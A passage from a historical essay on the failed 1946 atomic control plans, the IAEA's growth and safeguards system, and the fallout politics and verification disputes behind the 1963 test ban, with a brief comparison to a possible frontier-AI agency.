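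The Authority would therefore have controlled the whole chain of production. It would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and continually surveyed the world for more. It would have run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made fissionable material, and done its own research, including on weapons. States could have run power stations under licence and inspection, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by adding another isotope to make it useless in a bomb. Inspectors would still have looked for secret mines and factories.

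The plan also included a safeguard in case the system broke down. The Authority would have spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would have a decisive lead. A state that had kept its word would then lose less if others broke theirs. In the race models, a state with less to lose in this way needs less trust in the others before it will hold back.

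Some of the technical assumptions were weak. The report admitted that a determined state could remove the denaturant, and critics, including General Leslie Groves, the former head of the Manhattan Project, attacked the idea soon after publication. Summerscales explains that by the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was too plentiful for anyone to control all the mines.

### Two plans and a vote

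Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to lead the negotiations, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote important parts of it. He presented the result to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
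|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear industry** | Authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private industry mines and refines | States keep their industries and promise not to make weapons |
| **First step** | Sharing of information, in stages | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up last, with no date | Given up in stages as control takes effect | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking force |
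| **Violations** | No position on the veto | "Swift and sure" punishment, with no veto | Penalties under national law; Security Council veto remains |

In the autumn the Soviet position appeared to soften. One of Moscow's scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway, who examines Stalin and Molotov's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that their close attention to the negotiations does not mean that either thought an agreement possible or desirable.

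On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported the vote from the Commission, and the Australian delegation cabled the same count home that evening (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). Some accounts mistakenly describe this vote as a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and Zaidi and Dafoe also place it there. The veto came on 22 June 1948, when nine members of the Security Council voted to approve the Commission's proposals and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against.

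Besides the dispute over the veto on punishments, the Australian cable lists two Soviet objections. The Soviets objected that the control system would not sit clearly within the Security Council, and they thought a ban on atomic weapons ought to come first. Kihss, who called the 1946 vote a triumph for the American plan, was therefore too hopeful in thinking that the veto was the only major disagreement left.

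By 1948 American diplomats were mainly trying to win the argument in public. *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, a State Department telegram sent that June, told the delegation to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. In "the unlikely event of an affirmative Soviet vote", the delegation was to have the debate adjourned and wait for instructions.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the negotiators suspended their talks in November. Groves had usually predicted that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that it could take four, and they were off by only about a year.

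### Why control failed

The most obvious explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find little sign that he feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, since he expected to catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

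The order of steps gave Stalin another reason to refuse. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could continue making them. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that Moscow held only two cards, its scientific progress and its raw materials, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Gromyko Plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building some. *The Manhattan Project* records the Soviet argument that negotiations could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the other.

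The veto got more attention than it deserved. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. Moscow was concerned that the United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations. Skobel'tsyn thought that any international authority would in practice probably be American. Keeping the veto would have given the Soviet Union some protection but would not have removed that suspicion.

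Inspection was a deeper problem. Applying Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have satisfied the United States without seeming to Moscow a threat to its existence. The Soviet fear was reasonable, because American planners were struggling to find targets for an attack on Soviet atomic facilities, and a survey of Soviet resources could have supplied some. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

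Much of the plan's American support was also shallow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. Other officials expected negotiations to be popular and planned to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one because they believed the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. That belief came largely from Groves, who controlled the secret information behind such forecasts. Secrecy rules prevented Bush, Conant and other well-informed people from challenging him openly. Few officials knew how weak the American position was. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven by the end of that year.

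The proposals also came late. Hiroshima focused attention on atomic weapons about as strongly as any event could, but the first detailed plan was not ready until seven months later. By then news of Soviet atomic spies had alarmed the American public, and the diplomat George Kennan had sent Washington an influential telegram arguing against cooperation with Moscow. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan.

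### Was there a missed chance?

Some writers think a better approach might have succeeded. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), which draws on a 1996 essay by James Chace, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if Washington had followed Stimson and Acheson. In 1948, Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why atomic control had failed, but he also called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and criticised the United States for working through UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. Wu similarly faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements.

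Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, military parity, or much less conflict between the two powers in Europe and Asia.

For 1946 their view is more convincing. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb before Stimson put his covenant to the cabinet, so neither the covenant nor a more generous version of the Acheson-Lilienthal report could have reached him before he decided. Even a willing Soviet government would have faced Baruch's terms and the problem of inspection. An earlier chance, in 1944 or the first half of 1945, is harder to rule out because nobody tried Bohr's advice. Gromyko's remark could mean that Stalin would have built a bomb in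 any case, or that he built one partly because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. If the second reading is right, an early offer might have mattered. However, Soviet spies had been reporting on the Manhattan Project since 1943, and Stalin strongly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side. If several obstacles were each sufficient to prevent agreement, we cannot tell from the outcome which mattered most, or whether another agreement could succeed if it faced only one of them.

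### Fear of the bomb and fear of the rival

Alarm persuaded officials to consider an agency with powers they would have thought absurd a few years earlier, and it made international control official American policy. But the two governments feared different things, so they still wanted different agreements.

Americans worried about losing the secret of the atomic bomb and about what the Soviet Union would do with one. Most people Eberhart's team interviewed thought the world was safe as long as only the United States had the bomb, and very few considered how this monopoly looked from abroad. Soviet leaders worried about American coercion and attack. Each government could agree that atomic weapons were terrible and still conclude that the other should give up its advantage first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had warned of "the terrible fear which can do so much to engender the very thing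 feared".

More publicity about the bomb's effects might not have helped. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that impressing "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction" on democratic peoples would endanger the country if people in police states remained unaware of them, because fear on only one side would be a military weakness.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one change that could have produced an agreement was for leaders to be far more worried about the arms race itself. Such leaders would have seen their own next bomb as part of the danger. Baruch instead expected American bombs to keep the United States safe for decades, and Stalin expected Soviet bombs to end the Soviet Union's vulnerability.

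## How the International Atomic Energy Agency was created and gained powers

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped negotiating over atomic control in 1949. In 1957 they both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, although neither had become more willing to give up its bombs. The agency was possible because its founders asked much less of states than the Baruch Plan had. It would not take over any country's nuclear industry, and a country could join without accepting inspections. It gained most of its present powers later, as governments' fears changed.

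### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the American atomic monopoly was gone. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union set off what Washington believed was a hydrogen bomb. Canada had a large research reactor, and Norway and the Netherlands had built a reactor together. A 1946 American law forbade sharing atomic information even for industrial use, but it was not stopping other countries from developing the technology, and American companies had begun to worry about losing markets to British and Canadian competitors. Officials also thought it was too late for the disarmament Baruch had proposed, because nobody could now verify that neither side was hiding bombs or bomb material.

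In 1946 most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb. By 1953 their government was coming to accept that nuclear technology would spread whatever it did. This gave the government a reason to lead in supplying the technology and attach conditions, rather than leave other suppliers to sell it without conditions.

David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how the agency came to be proposed. Fischer helped negotiate its founding Statute and worked there until 1981, so he is well informed but not detached. A panel led by Oppenheimer had urged President Eisenhower to speak frankly to Americans about the arms race. The first drafts of a speech described little except atomic catastrophe, and Eisenhower wanted to offer a way out as well as a warning. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, given to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed that the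 nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (which can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. One attraction was that work could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of a complete system of worldwide inspection.

Eisenhower also hoped that these contributions would gradually shrink both arsenals until neither side could deliver a knock-out blow, but that part of the plan failed. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, and almost none of it reached the agency. During Eisenhower's presidency the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer's shorter retrospective, *Looking back*, identifies four main tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and finds that none was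 likely to be carried out soon when it opened in 1957.

### From Soviet refusal to the Statute

At first the Soviet Union refused to take part because, as in 1946, it wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. Molotov also objected that the scheme would spread bomb material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to his secretary of state that Molotov understood the technology better than the secretary did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop bomb material from spreading, the Americans could only answer that "ways could be found".

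In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It began drafting a statute with Britain, France and five uranium-producing countries, and in July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. Fischer thinks this would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years, and the thaw after Stalin's death surely helped. But by 1955 a Soviet refusal would also have left the West to run the agency, whereas in 1946 it had meant that there would be no agency. Both superpowers were by then offering reactors to win friends in the developing world.

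Other countries joined largely because they hoped to benefit from atomic energy. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and many governments started nuclear research programmes afterwards.

Twelve countries, now including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, settled most of the Statute in early 1956, and 81 states approved it unanimously that October. Under its terms, a state that received nuclear material or equipment through the agency would promise not to use it for any military purpose and would give inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" connected with it. Members that did not ask for such help only had to pay their dues.

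India objected most strongly to the safeguards. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, complained that allowing the agency to demand custody of surplus plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they were supposed to help. India also argued that safeguards on natural uranium favoured countries with their own deposits. It won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to a particular project.

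American officials also had doubts about Atoms for Peace. Promoting nuclear energy would give more countries the means to make bombs, and nobody knew whether effective safeguards were technically possible. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, concluded that the United States should nevertheless continue the program, because less careful suppliers would take its place if it withdrew.

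Two provisions of the Statute became more important later. The first gave control of safeguards to a small Board of Governors, where the leading nuclear countries could count on seats. The Board approves safeguards agreements, judges whether a state has broken one and reports violations directly to the UN Security Council. Thailand proposed the second, evidently with American encouragement. It let the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates thought this naive because no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting whole national nuclear programmes, so the founders had approved a major power more than ten years before most states had a reason to use it.

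### An inspectorate with almost nothing to inspect

The United States then weakened the agency it had created. Congress wanted to choose who received American reactors and fuel, so the United States supplied them directly rather than through the agency, and by the end of 1959 it had nuclear agreements with 42 countries. In 1958 it also accepted inspection by EURATOM, the atomic energy organisation of six Western European countries, as a substitute for the agency's. This kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s, including West Germany, the country whose nuclear industry most worried the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union therefore had little reason to support the agency's inspections and sided with India instead.

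The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. In 1959 Canada in effect gave Japan three tons of uranium for a research reactor, and both countries asked the agency to safeguard it, mainly to get the system started. The first general rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal power. States normally received at least a week's notice of an inspection and could reject any inspector. On its first inspection, in 1962, the agency checked the design of a research reactor in Norway that produced practically no power.

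### A fear the superpowers shared

In 1961 Soviet representatives were still calling safeguards a spider's web that capitalists had designed to hold back developing countries. But in June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, startled the Board by saying that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French negotiator, attributed the Soviet Union's new support for inspectors mainly to better relations after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war. Another possible cause was that the Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out. Fischer accepts that both may have contributed but has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. If he is right, the crisis made it easier to cooperate, but the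 Soviet Union backed inspectors because it feared West Germany in particular.

American leaders had a similar worry. France tested a bomb in 1960, President Kennedy said there could be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Both superpowers now believed that further spread would endanger them, and they could oppose it without giving up much. The transparency-security trade-off hardly affected them, since the inspectors would be looking at other countries' plants.

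With American and Soviet support, the agency's Board extended safeguards to reactors of any size in 1964, to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to fuel factories in 1968. The United States began requiring its customers to accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones. Every customer except Japan objected at first, but they all depended on American supplies. By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors. Annual spending on safeguards rose from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970.

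These agreements still applied only to particular plants or shipments. A state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another nearby, using its own uranium, that the inspectors had no right to enter.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed that gap for the states that joined it. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire a nuclear explosive and to place all their nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

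States accepted such unequal terms partly because many cared more about keeping their neighbours from getting the bomb than about getting it themselves. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to put their whole nuclear programmes under safeguards if West Germany did the same, as states would in an assurance game. Some countries were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and some would have been less safe with a bomb than without one.

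The agency then had to write a model agreement for inspecting entire countries. A committee in which 48 states took part finished it in eight months, by March 1971, under pressure from deadlines in the treaty. People still call it by its document number, INFCIRC/153, and call agreements based on it comprehensive safeguards agreements. The EURATOM countries secured a rule limiting routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. Japan wanted the agency to check only how each government ran its own controls, but the United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors also make their own measurements.

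Even then, Japan and the five EURATOM members without nuclear weapons would not ratify the treaty until they had negotiated their own terms. The EURATOM governments wanted their own inspectors to do the work, with the agency only making spot checks. They compromised on two inspectorates working side by side, and Japan obtained similar treatment. Both agreements took effect in 1977. By then West Germany and Italy had won long-term places on an enlarged Board, and poorer members were paying a reduced share of safeguards costs. The treaty's supporters had to offer industrial countries influence and protection from unfair treatment, as well as warn them about nuclear war.

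### How safeguards work

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. It then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", and for each area

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105. If a stocktaking finds only 104.2, inspectors have to decide whether the 0.8-kilogram shortfall is due to measurement error or theft.

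Fuel rods are easy to count, but liquids and powders are hard to measure exactly. When the agency first tested its methods at an American reprocessing plant, in 1967, less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for. In a plant handling eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent would be 24 kilograms. The agency assumes that a state could make its first bomb with 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

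The agency therefore checks accounts against physical evidence. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. Inspectors count and measure material, compare the results with the operator's records, and send samples to laboratories. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, analysts combine the results with each state's declarations and other information to reach a conclusion about that state. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own material, but they can make it likely that other governments will find out in time to respond.

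In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The whole agency, which also works on nuclear power, safety and medicine, has about 2,500 employees and 181 member states, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

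### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Before 1991, inspectors visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year and always found the declared fuel there. But the site had more than 80 other structures that inspectors had no routine right to enter, and a high earth bank hid many of them.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear programme to the agency, whose inspectors gained the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. They found three secret programmes to enrich uranium and a project to design a bomb. French and other estimates put the cost of doing the same in an industrial country at over $10 billion. In July 1991 the agency's Board found for the first time that a state had broken its safeguards agreement. Iraq, then a member of the Board, cast the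 only vote against.

The accounting had correctly shown that Iraq had not diverted significant amounts of declared material. The agency had expected a cheat to divert declared material, but Iraq had built undeclared plants instead. Governments now had to accept that they could learn little about a neighbour's other activities from a clean report on its declared material, which gave them a reason to allow inspectors more access.

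Hans Blix, the agency's director general, concluded that it could find secret sites if it had information about where to look (including from governments' intelligence services), the right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council. North Korea soon tested this conclusion. In 1992 the agency analysed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and American satellite images showed two buildings that looked like hidden waste stores. Blix demanded a "special inspection", which comprehensive agreements already allowed. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council only invited it to comply, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known programme but put off inspection of the buildings for years.

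The agency already had a right to visit undeclared sites, but using it amounted to a public accusation. The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, made some of this access routine. A state that accepts the protocol tells the agency about every building on its nuclear sites, and about factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, and can also take environmental samples, which laboratories check for minute traces of undeclared work. During 55 committee meetings, some European Union countries objected that the protocol would expose commercial secrets, conflict with their constitutions and burden only states without nuclear weapons. One answer to the concern about commercial secrets was "managed" access, which lets a plant's operator protect sensitive information.

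In Fischer's account, governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well and gave it more to do after something went wrong, whether a safeguards violation or a reactor accident such as Chernobyl. The 1960s fit this pattern less well, because both superpowers were then acting on a fear of what might happen. Unlike in 1945, the agency already existed when the focusing event of 1991 occurred, and it had inspectors, laboratories and a Board that could vote within weeks, but the protocol still took six years.

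States can also decline the protocol. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* counts 134 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol at the end of 2022, and 46 that had only the agreement. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of the 134. For the other 60, it was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared and could conclude this only about declared material.

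Inspection also depends on conditions that legal agreements cannot guarantee. The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when Israel began attacking the country's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025 (IAEA 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the agency's director general told its Board that full inspection had not resumed.

### The states that escape inspection

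The agency mainly binds countries that have already given up nuclear weapons, which critics have long objected to. The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors, and they choose which ones. The Soviet Union made such an offer only in 1982, and China's agreement took effect in 1989. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed reports and inspections rather like those in the treaty, except that they would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington and its allies rejected that proposal as too weak, but twenty years later both superpowers supported a similar system that did not cover them.

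The agency binds strong states as well as weak ones. Germany, Japan and Canada have all had large nuclear industries and could have built bombs, but they accepted legally binding inspection. Most did so once they knew that their competitors would face much the same rules. Fischer also argues that the agency got governments used to inspectors on their soil and so helped "in a modest way" to end the Cold War. This is plausible but hard to test.

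But the agency's growth is weak evidence that the leading powers would accept similar control over themselves. It gained authority when the two strongest states agreed on whom to restrain, could withhold technology that others wanted, and had to reveal almost nothing themselves. An agency for frontier AI would have to restrain the leading powers, so it could not count on any of these advantages. Each power would have to open its own most valuable facilities, and no stronger supplier could force it to. Starting with a weak agency would not solve this problem by itself, because the IAEA gained new powers only when its most powerful members wanted it to have them.

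## Fallout, public alarm and the test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restrained the strongest powers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Nine years of public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring this about, but the treaty is weaker evidence than it appears that frightened citizens can make governments accept limits. Fewer Americans wanted to stop testing than the protests suggested, and the three governments agreed only after they dropped the part of the ban that needed inspectors.

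### Castle Bravo and the fallout movement

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was far more powerful than its designers had expected, equivalent to 1,000 Hiroshima bombs according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, the Nuclear Museum reports. *The Bravo Accident* counts 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen who were significantly exposed to the fallout. The fishermen were the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, and one died within months.

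Their story made fallout an international issue. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and at Easter the Pope warned of the dangers. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a statement, signed by Albert Einstein shortly before his death, warning about the hydrogen bomb. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

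The most frightening part of fallout was strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes a national scare in 1959, when strontium-90 began to show up in American wheat and milk. In St Louis, researchers and volunteers had begun collecting children's baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that strontium-90 had risen in children born in the early 1950s. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* adds that evidence of testing also appeared in mothers' milk.

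The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a much later government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

For two years after Bravo, the Eisenhower administration mostly tried to improve its public relations. It showed a film of an earlier hydrogen bomb test on prime-time television and agreed to scientific studies of fallout, but it would not negotiate a ban. It seems to have worried more about foreign opinion than about protest at home. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," Eisenhower told his advisers in May 1954. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles,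 asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was halting its tests, which put the United States under great pressure to respond. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. After a last round of tests, the three powers opened negotiations in Geneva on 31 October, and a moratorium began.

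### What Americans thought about testing

Graham, whose study of polls also covered the Baruch Plan, reviewed 61 surveys on nuclear testing and a test ban. They showed that most Americans wanted the United States to keep testing unless the Soviet Union stopped too.

| Date | Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the US call off the rest of its planned hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
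| 1955 and early 1956 | Should the US continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or stop them now? | 80–84% continue |
| April 1957 | Is there "real danger" from the fallout of current tests? | 52% yes |
| May 1958 (Minnesota) | Should the US make its scheduled Pacific tests, or cancel them? | 62% make them; 24% cancel |
| March 1960 (Minnesota) | Would it be a good or a poor idea to start testing again this year? | 28% good; 51% poor |
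| September 1961 (Minnesota) | Should the US test again, now that the Soviet Union has? | 89% support testing |

Graham found a majority against American tests in the atmosphere only in March 1960. That poll is weak evidence of a change in national opinion, because it covered a single state and was taken during the moratorium, when stopping meant that both sides stopped. By mid-1961, before the Soviet Union resumed testing, most Americans again wanted the United States to test.

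Two poll questions from 1955 explain these answers. Pollsters asked the 80 per cent who wanted to continue testing whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Of these, 62 per cent said yes, which is half of the whole sample. Including the 15 per cent who wanted to stop regardless, 65 per cent of the sample favoured a mutual ban. Half the public therefore had the preferences of a player in an assurance game, wanting to stop testing if other countries did but to continue otherwise.

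Fear of fallout explains little of this. The share of people who could say roughly what fallout was rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, but only 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. In November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was yet enough radiation in the air to be dangerous. Graham concludes that fallout had a limited influence on both public attitudes and government decisions. This may slightly understate its influence, because people asked for a reason often give only one, and much of the foreign pressure on Washington began with fallout.

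Graham thinks campaigners misread the public. When Adlai Stevenson ran against Eisenhower in 1956, he proposed that the United States take the lead in stopping large hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower presented this as giving up tests without a verified agreement, and won easily. Protest groups kept emphasising fallout and a moratorium for years, when they could have won over far more people by calling for a treaty that bound both sides.

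Opinion abroad was more critical of the United States. In September 1961 Gallup asked whether recent American actions were to blame for the Soviet decision to resume testing. In three large American cities, 5 per cent thought those actions were considerably to blame, compared with 16 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in New Delhi. TIME's *The Atom* reported that officials who opposed new American tests were worried less about fallout than about an international political disaster.

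### Earthquakes and inspectors

A nuclear explosion in the air produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse and debris that the wind carries across borders. An underwater explosion sends sound a long way through the sea. Other countries can detect either kind from outside the testing state's territory. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor, which is hard to tell from an earthquake if the explosion is small.

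Scientists from both sides studied the problem in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or how the control body would decide which suspicious tremors needed an on-site inspection.

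In January 1959 the White House's science advisers announced that new data made underground tests much harder to identify. Soviet negotiators called this a diversion and challenged the numbers. The numbers were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Groves's forecasts of a Soviet bomb had gone unchallenged in 1946 for much the same reason.

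The argument then narrowed to how many times a year inspectors could visit. According to TIME's chronology, the United States had suggested 20 visits by August 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. American officials had arrived at 20 by aiming to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If inspectors chose at random, a single secret test would have a 20 per cent chance of a visit, and a state that carried out five would run a 68 per cent risk of a visit to at least one site. With three visits a year, those figures fall to 3 and 14 per cent. In practice, inspectors would have started with the most suspicious tremors, which would have raised these chances under either quota.

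Even a few visits were a security risk for Moscow. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American aims made this transparency-security trade-off worse. Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to put "qualified observers" inside a closed society, so the Soviet complaint about spies was not just propaganda.

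American politics made compromise difficult. Some officials would have accepted an imperfect verification system, because even a modest risk of discovery might deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. Edward Teller, a physicist and former director of a weapons laboratory, argued that a state could muffle an underground explosion. ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, adds that Western governments feared setting a bad precedent for later treaties.

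### From the missile crisis to Moscow

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev were keener to reach an agreement, and both made concessions on inspections. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections in November 1961, but by the end of 1962 he was again willing to consider two or three. The United States reduced its demand to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. They still could not agree on the number of inspections or on what inspectors would be allowed to do.

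Both leaders also worried about other countries. Kennedy saw a test ban as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and his advisers discussed joint military action with the Soviet Union if China went ahead anyway. Khrushchev feared a West German bomb and was quarrelling openly with China. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

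In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had raised the idea of a partial ban that would allow underground tests. Its 1962 draft was close to the final treaty, so the negotiators had a text ready. Khrushchev had always refused. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, according to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev said he could accept a limited ban because it would avoid the question of inspections.

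Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Harriman reported that day, in a telegram excerpted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing. They said that their governments preferred a complete ban but would accept one covering only three environments, without inspection. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the agreement to 25 July, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

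### How Kennedy won the Senate

In May a private count had shown that a comprehensive ban would fall ten votes short of the two-thirds that Kennedy needed in the Senate. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff could also have defeated any treaty, and in April they had argued that American superiority required tests "in all environments". They approved the limited treaty after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better American monitoring of other countries.

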